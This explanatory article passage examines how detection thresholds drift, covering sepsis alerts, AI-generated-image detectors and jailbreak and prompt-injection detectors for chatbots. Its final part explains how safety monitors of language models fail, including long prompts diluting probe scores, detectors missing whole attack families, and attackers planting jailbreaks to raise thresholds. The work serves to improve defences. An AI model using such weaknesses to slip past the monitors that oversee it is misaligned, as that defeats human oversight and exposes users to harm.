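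Slow changes can also damage the model's ranking of patients by risk. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* applied a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 to patients from 2017–2019, with the threshold at 10% risk. Among 100 patients, the model missed one more of the 11 with sepsis and raised seven more false alarms among the other 89. Because both kinds of error increased, changing the threshold could not undo the damage.

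### Labels that depend on the alert

A hospital could avoid these assumptions by setting the threshold on recent patients with known diagnoses, but no single test can confirm or rule out sepsis. Researchers often use the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires organ failure close to the time of a suspected infection. Software that applies this definition to hospital records typically identifies a suspected infection from a doctor's orders for a culture and antibiotics. The label is therefore based partly on decisions that the alert was supposed to influence, and is available only after those decisions have been made.

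Successful early treatment can make an alert seem worse than it is. Suppose that 100 patients would develop sepsis without early treatment, and the alert flags 60 of them. Early treatment keeps 20 of the 60 from meeting the criteria for sepsis. The records will then show 80 septic patients, 40 of whom the model flagged, so its measured sensitivity is 50% instead of 60%. The 20 patients whose sepsis was prevented count as false alarms. A team trying to restore the 60% would lower the threshold unnecessarily.

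The bias can also go the other way. If a doctor responds to an alert by ordering a culture and antibiotics for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, the patient may then count as septic and the alert as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this risk in their own study, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They are somewhat reassured that recorded sepsis rates didn't change when the new model was introduced, though prevented cases could have offset extra sepsis labels.

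Payment rules can change the labels too. Finlayson and colleagues' *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* cites research in which recorded severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold, effectively overnight, after the US introduced new billing codes. A threshold reset on those labels would have reflected the change in billing.

Doctors often act on suspected sepsis before the alert can influence them. In Michigan's records from 2018 to 2020, tests or treatment suggesting that doctors suspected sepsis came before the patient met the sepsis criteria in 84.8% of septic stays. Kamran and colleagues therefore evaluated the original model at three cut-off times, each with a threshold of 6.

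| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is no better than guessing. Much of the model's apparent performance came from patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis, and changing the threshold cannot turn those detections into early warnings. Scores calculated earlier also use fewer test results, which explains some of the decline in AUC.

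Other models learn from doctors' behaviour in the same way. Boulanger (2026), in *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, built one that predicts when cardiac patients will deteriorate, with an AUC of 0.816. A version using only 29 inputs that recorded how staff had documented and managed each patient, with no physiological measurements, reached 0.767. Removing those inputs from the full model lowered its AUC by only 0.007, so they add little accuracy, but a change in how staff document care could still shift its scores.

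A silent trial, in which the model scores patients but nobody sees the results, gives the cleanest labels. Silent trials are easy to run before launch but hard to run afterwards. The four health systems in the 2026 study already relied on sepsis alerts for patient care and couldn't turn them off for a comparison.

### Local tuning in 2025 and 2026

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its model, which uses decision trees and which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. By August 2025, organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still had the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits after each of four health systems had tuned it on local records. They then looked for the threshold that gave 60% sensitivity at each health system.

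| Health system | Threshold | AUC | False positive rate | Precision | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 17% | 13% | 4.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 12% | 26% | 6.4% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 37 | 0.90 | 6% | 25% | 3.5% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 35 | 0.92 | 4% | 20% | 1.8% |

The hospitals still needed different thresholds after local retraining. Prevalence doesn't explain the differences, since Michigan had more than twice as much sepsis as MetroHealth but needed a much lower threshold. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting infections that patients arrive with than those they catch in hospital. At Michigan, 39% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 60% at MetroHealth and 72% at Emory.

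The 60% figure also overstates sensitivity. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the study left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that time. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all septic patients. If they count as missed, sensitivity there is about 42%.

Nobody tested the same model without local tuning at these sites, so the benefit of tuning is unknown. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* evaluated the second version without local tuning at another health system. The AUC was 0.86, within the range of the four tuned models. At a threshold of 25, sensitivity was 62% and precision was 14.5%. The second version is clearly better than the first, which had a pooled AUC of 0.65 in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*,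 but the improvement may come more from the new model than from local data.

Even within one organisation, the best threshold depends on which patients are in the sample. Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained version silently at the hospitals of Mass General Brigham in 2024. The threshold with the best balance of sensitivity and specificity was 9 for all 198,494 visits and 18 for patients admitted through the emergency department. Two thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, very few of whom had sepsis. These people are easy to tell apart from septic patients, and excluding them lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75. If a hospital suddenly lost its milder cases, as many did in 2020, its old threshold would be too low even if the model scored every remaining patient exactly as before.

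Prevalence also depends on how sepsis is defined. In the same visits, it was 2.9% under Sepsis-3, 2.0% under the definition US public health authorities use for surveillance, and 1.2% under criteria based on the government's quality measure. The AUC varied across definitions too, from 0.85 to 0.94, so the odds formula can't convert a threshold from one definition to another.

Dutta and colleagues found no drift over six months. They also found no loss of accuracy, at least under the Sepsis-3 definition, when they counted only scores from before doctors ordered antibiotics. But when they counted only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The newer version may therefore still depend partly on doctors' suspicions.

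Automatic recalibration is at an earlier stage. Boulanger's system monitors whether predicted risks match outcomes and refits a site's scores when the two diverge. So far it has been tested only retrospectively, on 5,049 patients from the same database that supplied the training data. In live use, it would also need outcome data that its own alerts hadn't affected.

### Who may change the threshold

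Hospitals set the threshold for Epic's model themselves, and Michigan's committee could switch the alerts off within days. But when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device, the company generally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Changing the threshold can have that effect even if the model stays the same.

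Since December 2022, US law has allowed manufacturers to get certain changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission, provided that it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. FDA guidance from December 2024, which the agency reissued in August 2025, recommends three parts for AI software:

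- A description of the modifications lists the specific changes, and says whether they will be automatic or manual and whether they will apply everywhere or only at certain sites.
- A modification protocol explains which data the manufacturer will use, how it will retrain the model if necessary, which tests the new version must pass, and how it will release the update and inform users.
- An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others, and explains how the tests keep the risks under control.

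For a sepsis alert, such a plan might let the threshold move between 5 and 8 at each hospital to keep sensitivity above 60%. It would have to state the definition of sepsis, the number of labelled patients, the highest acceptable false positive rate, and what happens if no threshold in the range meets both limits. A plan that relied on estimated prevalence would also need a way to detect changes in the patients' features, because adjusting the threshold for prevalence when those features have changed could make the alert perform worse.

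## Detectors of AI-generated images when new generators appear

The cause of drift is usually clearer for detectors of AI-generated images than it was for sepsis detectors in the spring of 2020, when nobody could tell whether sepsis had become more common or other patients had started to look septic. An event here is a fake, meaning an image from a generator such as Midjourney or Stable Diffusion, and a non-event is a real image, usually a photograph. Photographs change slowly, but new generators appear often and produce fakes that differ from older ones.

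Most of these detectors give each image a score between 0 and 1 and label it fake if the score is above 0.5. CNNSpot, a 2020 detector, was trained on real photographs and fakes from ProGAN, a 2018 generator. Yang and colleagues tested it on equal numbers of real and fake images. It classified 100% of them correctly when the fakes came from ProGAN, but only 51% when they came from Midjourney, barely above the 50% it would have scored by labeling every image real.

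Yang and colleagues think that such detectors learn to detect the flaws of one generator, such as odd frequency patterns, and classify any image without them as real. That would explain why the scores of real images stay the same while fakes from new generators score lower.

### Adding one number to every score

Yang and colleagues correct the detector's scores by adding the same number to every logit, which leaves the network unchanged. The logit of a score s is ln(s/(1−s)), the logarithm of the odds that the score implies, so a score of 0.5 has a logit of 0. Adding 2 to every logit, for example, turns a score of 0.2 into 0.65 and has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.12.

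Their argument for it starts from Bayes' theorem. A well-trained detector's logit is

ln[p_old(x | fake) / p(x | real)] + ln[π/(1−π)],

where p_old(x | fake) is how likely the old generator is to produce image x, p(x | real) is how likely x is among real images, and π is the prevalence of fakes in training. With a new generator, the best logit has p_new in place of p_old and possibly a new π. Yang and colleagues assume that real images have not changed, so p(x | real) cancels when they subtract the old logit from the new one. That leaves a constant for prevalence and ln[p_new(x | fake) / p_old(x | fake)], which they assume is about the same for all of the new generator's images.

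Taken literally, the second assumption describes a generator that makes a narrower range of the same fakes. Probabilities must add up to one, so if every new fake is ten times as likely under the new generator as under the old one, all the new fakes must fall within a region that held a tenth of the old ones. But a new generator usually makes fakes with different flaws, so the case for the correction rests mainly on the experiments.

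### Accuracy before and after

The correction has a labelled and an unlabelled version, both of which use 100 images by default. Yang and colleagues drew these images at random from the test data. The labelled version estimates one smooth distribution for the logits of the real images and another for those of the fakes, then picks the threshold that gives the lowest sum of the error rates on real and fake images. The unlabelled version sets the threshold at the average logit of the 100 images.

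Yang and colleagues tested both on nine published detectors and two benchmarks. For AIGCDetectBenchmark, the detectors were trained on ProGAN images and tested on images from 16 generators. For GenImage, they were trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 images and tested on images from eight generators. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent.

| Detector | AIGCDetect, original | With labels | Without labels | GenImage, original | With labels | Without labels |
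|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot | 71 | 78 | 78 | 69 | 74 | 71 |
| FreDect | 64 | 69 | 65 | 70 | 76 | 73 |
| Fusing | 69 | 78 | 76 | 76 | 90 | 81 |
| LNP | 81 | 88 | 87 | 75 | 87 | 87 |
| LGrad | 77 | 80 | 79 | 72 | 77 | 76 |
| UnivFD | 78 | 86 | 86 | 77 | 82 | 82 |
| RINE | 87 | 95 | 94 | 82 | 98 | 98 |
| AIDE | 93 | 94 | 94 | 88 | 93 | 91 |
| Effort | 79 | 89 | 85 | 91 | 97 | 96 |

Every average improved, and results were similar with only ten calibration images. The clearest threshold failure was RINE's on the generator GLIDE, where its accuracy was 53%. If RINE correctly classified nearly all the real images, as it did in the Stable Diffusion test, it caught only about 6% of the fakes. The labelled correction raised its accuracy to 97%, because RINE already gave GLIDE's fakes higher scores than real images.

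CNNSpot had a ranking failure on BigGAN, another GenImage generator. Its accuracy was 50% before the correction and 49% with the labelled version. With the unlabelled version, accuracy fell to 38%, which means that CNNSpot flagged real images more often than fakes.

The correction also did little on Chameleon, a benchmark whose fakes had all fooled human judges. About 57% of its images are real, and seven of the nine detectors started with an accuracy of 57–59%, hardly better than calling every image real. With labels, the correction raised RINE's accuracy by 0.3 points and CNNSpot's by 9. Without labels, it made three detectors worse. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the scores of real and fake images overlap heavily on Chameleon and that a single shift may not be enough.

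### False accusations

Few websites would accept the two assumptions behind using accuracy on a balanced test set, that half of all images are fake and that missing a fake is as bad as flagging a real image as fake.

Suppose the logits of real images follow a normal distribution with mean −8 and standard deviation 4. Logits of fakes have the same spread, with a mean of 8 for the old generator and −2 for the new one. At the original threshold of 0, the detector catches 98% of the old fakes and 31% of the new ones, and flags 2.3% of real images. For equal numbers of real images and new fakes, the best threshold is −5, which catches 77% of the new fakes but flags 23% of real images.

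On a site where 100 of 10,000 images are fakes from the new generator, this reset would catch 46 more fakes and wrongly accuse about 2,000 more people of posting one. If the site chose its original threshold to limit false accusations, it should keep that threshold, because the real images have not changed.

The unlabelled version performs even worse on this site. The average logit is −7.94, almost exactly the average for real images, so the detector would flag about half of the real images. The method worked in the benchmarks because half of the calibration images were fake. To assemble such a sample, an operator would need to know which images were fake, and would therefore already have labels.

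A correction for one generator can also be wrong for a mixture of generators. In the example, the best threshold is 0 for the old generator, −5 for the new one, and about −3.2 if each produces half of the fakes. Every further generator changes the best threshold. Yang and colleagues tested each generator separately, so their results don't show how well one correction would work for all 16.

Their calibration samples are also too small to control the false positive rate. An operator who sees no false positives among about 50 real images can only conclude that the rate is probably below 6%. But real images are easy to collect, so an operator could combine a small sample of new fakes with thousands of real images.

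### The newest generators

The generators in these two benchmarks date from 2023 or earlier. In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on images from 19 generators and tested them on images from more recent ones. At a threshold of 0.5, average sensitivity was 72% on the validation images and 45% on the hardest test set, in which 14 of the 16 generators date from 2025 or 2026. The false positive rate was 16% on both. This looks like the pattern Yang and colleagues describe, in which only the fakes score lower.

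But the AUC fell too, from 0.87 to 0.75. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, that drop alone would cut sensitivity from 72% to about 48% at the same false positive rate. So most of the loss was probably a ranking failure. The best threshold for balanced data would raise the false positive rate to about 32% and improve accuracy by only about four points. (This is a rough estimate, since it treats the average of many different detectors as one detector.)

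Low sensitivity at a threshold of 0.5 doesn't always mean the threshold is misplaced. One of the detectors, DMID, had an AUC of 0.92 on a version of the generator FLUX.1 but caught only 35% of its fakes, while flagging fewer than 1% of real images. If the scores of real and fake images follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.92 and a false positive rate of 1% imply a sensitivity of about 37%, so DMID caught about as many fakes as its AUC allowed at such a low false positive rate.

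A generator's novelty alone doesn't explain which fakes are hard to detect. On the validation images, the average AUC was 0.864 for generators the detectors had trained on and 0.870 for those they hadn't. The hardest test set also contains images that Gushchin and colleagues selected because they closely resemble real ones.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?*, found a similar decline in published detectors. SimplicityPrevails, one of the best, had an average AUC of 0.98 on seven standard benchmarks and 0.87 on eight sets with the latest generators. The average of its sensitivity and specificity on the latest sets was 79%. Under the same bell-curve assumption, choosing the best threshold for each set would raise this only to about 80%. Some detectors would gain more from a new threshold. On one of these sets, OmniAID reached only 61%, while the estimate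 from its AUC was about 80%.

### When compression changes the real images

Websites compress and resize nearly everything users upload, which undermines the assumption that real images stay the same. In *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence*, Shahriyar, Sehili and colleagues (2026) measured how JPEG compression affects a detector of fake chest X-rays. They set its threshold for a 5% false positive rate on 3,000 genuine X-rays, then saved test images as JPEGs at quality 75, a common setting. The fakes came from a generator the detector had not trained on.

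| Images and threshold | False positive rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed, original threshold | 82.0% | 98.7% |
| Compressed, threshold reset on compressed genuine X-rays | 6.5% | 48.6% |

Compression had raised the scores of genuine images, so the threshold had to go up, whereas a new generator usually requires a lower one. Raising the threshold fixed the false alarms, but compression had also cut the AUC from 0.987 to 0.841, so the detector still ranked generated images above genuine ones less reliably. Training on processed images helped more, raising sensitivity by an average of 15 points across 13 kinds of processing, with slightly fewer false alarms.

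The detector's scores for genuine X-rays can also shift without extra compression. At the original threshold, it flagged 59% of the genuine X-rays in a collection from another institution as AI-generated.

In other detectors, compression makes fakes look real. *Few-Shot Synthetic Image Attribution* (2025) found that most of the detectors it tested failed on fakes with only slight JPEG compression, often calling them real. The training data may be the cause. According to Xu and colleagues, all the real images in GenImage's training set are JPEGs and all the fakes are PNGs, so a detector can learn to recognise the file format. When they fine-tuned a large vision model on crops of these images at their original resolution, it caught only 1.2% of fakes in JPEG format. GenImage's test images have the same difference in format, which may have inflated some of the accuracies in the table above,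 both before and after correction.

Xu and colleagues propose a correction that varies from image to image. They saved the same photographs in 133 combinations of size and file format and measured how far each combination moved the detector's score. For a new image, their software infers the likely format from the image itself and subtracts the matching shift. For the WebP format, this reduced the average shift in the scores of real images from 0.9 standard deviations to 0.2. But WebP had hardly changed the scores of fakes, so the same subtraction lowered them by about one standard deviation. The correction still improved the ranking overall, raising the average AUC from 0.90 to 0.95 with the least favourable pairing of formats for real and fake images.

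### Finding out about a new generator

An operator can only correct for a new generator after learning that it exists. The number of alarms is not a reliable sign of this, because a new generator can either lower or raise it. In the example with 10,000 images a day, the detector raises about 323 alarms a day if all 100 fakes come from the old generator. If the people who post them switch to the new one, alarms fall to about 256. But if the new generator attracts new users who post another 100 fakes a day, alarms rise by about 31. Alarms can also rise because the site has changed its compression.

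Checking a random sample of unflagged images would be more direct but slow. After the switch, the detector would miss about 69 fakes a day, leaving them among some 9,700 unflagged images, so a reviewer who checked 1,000 would see about seven. The reviewer would also have to recognise them as fake, which people often fail to do with Chameleon's fakes.

When a company publicly announces a generator, the operator can use it to make example images. Gushchin and colleagues obtained images from nine commercial generators, including GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2, through public interfaces. They used software to describe real images and turned the descriptions into prompts, so that the fakes showed similar subjects. An operator could do the same with photographs from its own site and then compress the results as the site does. The sample would still differ from what users post, because people pick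 their best images and edit them.

This doesn't work for private generators or unannounced modified versions. Methods that learn to identify a new generator from a few examples don't solve the problem either, because somebody has to find the examples first. Shahriyar and colleagues argue that medical archives should instead require a verifiable record of where each image came from. That would protect an archive from unknown generators, but most photographs online have no such record.

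## Jailbreak and adversarial-input detectors when ordinary traffic changes

Detectors that protect AI models from attack often receive harmless inputs that differ from those developers used to set the threshold, while the attacks stay the same. Detectors of AI-generated images have the opposite problem.

An event here is an attack, either a jailbreak prompt or an adversarial image. An adversarial image contains small changes, often invisible to people, that make an image classifier give the wrong answer. Many detectors look for signs of an attack in the activations of the model they protect, which are the numbers each layer produces as the model processes an input. The simplest of these detectors, a linear probe, computes a score as a weighted sum of the activations, using weights learned from harmless and malicious examples. The probe takes little extra computation because the model has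 to compute the activations anyway. If the score is above the threshold, the software can block the input or pass it to a slower, more accurate check.

### A threshold from curated prompts

*Beyond AUROC* tests four internal detectors on four open chat models and twelve families of published jailbreaks. The researchers set each threshold for a 5% false positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They applied the same thresholds to 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection that real users had typed, and got these false positive rates:

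| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |

MTK compares a prompt's activations with those of 800 harmless and 800 malicious reference prompts. GradSafe and HiddenDetect use other internal signals.

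On WildChat, a second collection of user prompts, the false positive rate exceeded 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. The exception was HiddenDetect on Mistral, at 1.6%. The 20 combinations include a simpler fifth detector, which only measures how improbable the text is.

A sample of 200 prompts gives an imprecise threshold, so some of these rates could be too high by chance. The researchers calculated that chance could explain rates up to about 9%, and 12 of the 16 figures in the table are higher. They also reset MTK's threshold on ToxicChat samples as small as the Dolly sample. The false positive rate stayed below the one the Dolly threshold had produced, so the kind of prompt was responsible for the higher rate, not the number of prompts.

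Removing WildChat prompts with obvious jailbreak phrases changed little, so undetected attacks among the supposedly harmless prompts don't explain the result either. MTK and the linear probe gave Dolly prompts unusually low scores because their harmless examples included other Dolly prompts, which partly explains their results. But GradSafe had no such advantage on Dolly and still exceeded the target on every model. Thresholds transferred better between the two collections of user prompts than from Dolly to either of them, though not perfectly.

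### The price of resetting it

When the researchers reset MTK's threshold on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts, its false positive rate on other ToxicChat prompts returned to between 3.2% and 5.4%. The reset also lowered its average sensitivity across the twelve attack families, from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama 2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama 3.

The attacks' scores hadn't changed. The old threshold caught more attacks because it was lower, but it also flagged nearly a quarter of ordinary users' prompts on Llama 2. A developer who tested on Dolly could correctly report 96.5% sensitivity at a 5% false positive rate, but the detector wouldn't achieve both with the chatbot's users.

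Suppose a chatbot receives a million prompts a day, of which 1,000 are attacks spread evenly over the twelve families. MTK on Llama 2 would give these results:

| Threshold | False alarms | Attacks caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% budget, set on Dolly | 235,764 | 965 | 0.4% |
| 5% budget, set on ToxicChat | 53,946 | 570 | 1.0% |
| 1% budget, set on ToxicChat | 13,986 | 125 | 0.9% |

In every row, at least 99% of the alarms are false, so none of these thresholds would be suitable for blocking prompts automatically. The detector could still be useful for choosing which prompts get a second check.

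### A high AUC with almost no detections

Averages over attack families hide large differences. After the reset, MTK caught only 11.4% of attacks in the SAA family on Llama 2 and 0.2% on Llama 3, even though its AUCs for that family were 0.942 and 0.918.

When attacks have nearly identical scores, a small change in the false-alarm budget can determine whether a detector with a high AUC catches all of them or none. Imagine 1,000 ordinary prompts and 100 attacks that all have the same score, with 58 of the ordinary prompts scoring higher. Each attack outscores the other 942 ordinary prompts, so the AUC is 0.942. A 5% budget allows 50 false alarms, which puts the threshold among those 58 prompts and above every attack, so sensitivity is zero. A 6% budget allows 60 false alarms, so the threshold can drop just below the attacks and the detector catches all of them.

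The real scores on Llama 2 came close to this. Sensitivity rose from 11.4% to 100% as the measured false positive rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%, a difference of 11 of the 500 test prompts. If the scores had followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.942 would have meant a sensitivity of about 73% at a false positive rate of 5.4%.

Whether the detector catches this family therefore depends partly on chance. A threshold that leaves 50 of 1,000 prompts above it could have a true false positive rate anywhere from about 3.7% to 6.5%. An operator who saw the whole curve might accept two more false alarms per 100 prompts to catch the family reliably. On Llama 3, the threshold would have to be lowered further because, judging by the AUC, roughly 8% of ordinary prompts score above a typical SAA attack.

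At the 5% budget, 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model had a sensitivity below 20% on at least one sizeable family where their AUC was 0.85 or more. At a 1% budget, the highest average sensitivity of any internal detector was 41.6%, for the linear probe on Llama 3.

Detectors missed some attacks because they scored them lower than ordinary prompts. HiddenDetect on Llama 3 nearly always did this with SAA prompts, giving it an AUC of 0.09. The detector that measures how improbable the text is caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models, even with false alarms limited to 1%, but its average AUC over all the attack families was below 0.6. Combining it with an internal detector might help, although the two would have to share one limit on false alarms.

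The researchers also replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference prompts with prompts resembling SAA attacks and reset the threshold. On Llama 3, sensitivity to SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average sensitivity to the other families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered both figures, from 43.8% to 32.4% for SAA and from 47.2% to 9.5% for the other families. Anyone who updates a detector for one new attack should therefore retest it on all the old ones.

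The four chat models date from 2023 and 2024 and have seven or eight billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to newer, larger models. Some of the GradSafe and HiddenDetect results also come from adapting the detectors to models that the detectors' developers had not used. The mismatch between curated and real prompts is a more general problem because it doesn't depend on a particular model.

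### Noisy and pixelated images

Image detectors have the same problem when the quality of ordinary images drops. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) built a detector of adversarial images that gives a high score when the activations in different layers don't fit together as they do for ordinary images. They trained it only on harmless images and set its threshold to give a 5% false positive rate on 5,000 clean ones. They then altered other harmless images in five ways.

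| Change to harmless images | False positive rate, original threshold | After resetting on images with the same change |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| Contrast | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| Blur | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| Random noise | 35.0% | 5.2% |
| Pixelation | 78.8% | 4.9% |

Resetting the threshold controlled the false alarms without retraining. But this test used only harmless images. The new thresholds for noise and pixelation must be much higher, and they probably let through attacks that the old threshold would have caught.

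A threshold set on noisy images can also be wrong for clean ones. In a related analysis with a different score, Yun and colleagues found that a threshold set on noisy images alone had a false positive rate of 65.6% on cropped ones. Setting the threshold on a mixture of cropped, mirrored and noisy images kept the rate between 4.3% and 5.6% for all three. The mixed threshold caught 88% of attacks, compared with 96% for a threshold set on cropped images alone. As in the driving example, an operator who can recognise the conditions could use a separate threshold for each and avoid some of this loss in detection.

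### How many harmless inputs a threshold needs

A quantile threshold depends on only a few high scores. If the threshold is set on 200 ordinary prompts for a 5% false positive rate, about ten of them score above it, and a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 2.4% to 9%. For a 1% rate, only two score above it, and the interval runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%, or from one ordinary prompt in 800 to one in 28.

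Yun and colleagues measured this variation by drawing 100 random calibration sets of each size. The standard deviation of the false positive rate was 2.0 percentage points with 100 images per set, 0.6 points with 1,000, and 0.25 points with 2,500. The last figure is too low because all the sets came from the same 5,000 images, so large sets overlap heavily. For independent sets, it should be about 0.44 points.

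They also use a slightly stricter version of the quantile rule. For n harmless scores and a false positive budget α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 200 scores, this rule leaves nine above the threshold for a 5% budget and one for a 1% budget. Leaving nine gives an average false positive rate of 10/201, just under 5%, over many calibration sets, while leaving ten would give 11/201, or 5.5%. The rule keeps the average within the budget as long as future harmless inputs come from the same source, but the rate for a particular threshold can still exceed it. The rule needs at least 99 calibration inputs for a 1% budget and 999 for a 0.1% budget, because with fewer the detector never raises an alarm.

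An operator needs many harmless prompts to estimate a detector's false positive rate precisely. The margin of error, as a share of the rate, is about 2 divided by the square root of the number of harmless prompts that score above the threshold. Estimating the rate to within a fifth of its value therefore takes about 100 such prompts. That means scoring 2,000 harmless prompts in total for a target rate of 5%, 10,000 for 1% and 100,000 for 0.1%.

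At such strict budgets, a few unnoticed attacks in the sample can push the threshold too high. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) checked about 19,700 WildChat prompts and found 54 jailbreaks. A threshold set on those prompts with a 0.1% budget would flag only about 20 of them, so even a detector that scored all 54 jailbreaks above every other prompt would miss about 34. An attacker could also raise the threshold deliberately by planting jailbreaks in the sample.

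### Long prompts

A threshold that works for short prompts can fail badly for long ones. A probe usually scores each token (a word or piece of a word) and then combines the scores into one. If it averages them, a long prompt dilutes the effect of an attack. A malicious request of 100 tokens, whose tokens each score 5 points above the surrounding text, raises the average score of a 1,000-token prompt by 0.5 but raises the average of a 900,000-token prompt by less than 0.001.

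Using the highest token score avoids dilution but gives long prompts more chances to cause a false alarm. Suppose each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others. A harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens then triggers an alarm 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens triggers an alarm 59% of the time.

Both failures occurred when Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). They chose thresholds on shorter prompts, weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, and then tested the probes on prompts that contained whole codebases. The harmless prompts in that test averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

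| How the probe combines token scores | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99% |
| Weighted average that the probe learns | 0.3% | 0.0% | 88% |
| Highest token scores | 1.1% | 82% | 0% |
| Highest weighted average of ten neighbouring tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3% |
| Learned weighted average, trained on long prompts too | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1% |

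A separate threshold for long prompts would probably help the probe that uses the highest scores, because it missed no long attacks and could therefore use a stricter threshold. It would help the plain average much less, because an attack changes that average too little to stand out from the ordinary differences between prompts.

Kramár and colleagues changed the probes instead. Probes that averaged over ten tokens at a time did well on long prompts without being trained on any, whereas training on long prompts took 22 times the resources of training on short ones. Their findings informed probes that Google now uses in Gemini. They also had the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash recheck the roughly 8% of prompts with the least certain probe scores. This gave a lower overall error than using the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide.

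Length can also inflate a probe's apparent accuracy. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) examines one pair of datasets in which the harmful prompts averaged 86 characters and the harmless ones 74, and length alone separated them with an AUC of 0.654. A probe that had partly learned to measure length would seem more accurate on such data than it really was, and its false positive rate would rise if ordinary users started to write longer prompts.

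Detectors that read only the text, not the activations, have similar trouble with documents. In *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026) ran eleven of them on 683 ordinary commercial contracts. These detectors look for hidden instructions to an AI system that reads the document. At their default thresholds, they flagged from 0% to 92% of the contracts, depending on the detector.

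The software split each contract into chunks and flagged the whole contract if any chunk scored above the threshold. With 30 independent chunks and a false positive rate of 1% per chunk, it would flag 26% of harmless contracts. The surrounding text also diluted malicious instructions. One detector flagged three of four blunt malicious instructions when they appeared alone, but only 2% of the contracts that contained them.

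Resetting the thresholds would not have fixed most of these detectors, because they also ranked contracts poorly. A pair of general language models did much better. Claude Haiku 4.5 read each contract, and the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 checked its alarms. Together they found 90% of the instructions the detectors were designed to catch, with no false alarms on the 683 contracts.

### Thresholds in deployed chatbots

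Real traffic can also trigger fewer refusals than the calibration data. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that Anthropic built to stop its chatbot Claude from helping with weapons of mass destruction. The team set one classifier's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, it refused 0.038%. An older system with the same target refused 0.073%.

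Anthropic's earlier paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports a similar difference. The researchers allowed up to 5% false positives on single-message WildChat prompts, but on 5,000 real conversations the classifiers raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. WildChat may contain more suspicious-looking prompts than Anthropic's customers write.

A threshold that is too high for the traffic is easy to overlook because it doesn't annoy users. If the system refuses less than half the conversations its budget allows, the operator could lower the threshold and catch more attacks.

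Anthropic's newest system in the 2026 paper uses two thresholds. A linear probe reads every conversation and sends about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier, and the final decision combines both scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. A false alarm from the probe usually leads only to some extra computation, so the probe's threshold can be far lower than that of a detector that blocks users directly.

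### Attackers who adapt

In the cases discussed so far, the ordinary inputs changed while the attacks stayed fixed. Piet and colleagues tracked changes in both ordinary inputs and attacks over ten months of 2023, using dated user prompts and jailbreaks that circulated online. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

Retraining the detector every week on its own predictions kept up with this slow change. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, average sensitivity was 99.7%, compared with 95.8% without retraining. But the retrained detector caught only 9% and 12% of the prompts from two kinds of automated attack that were absent from the data.

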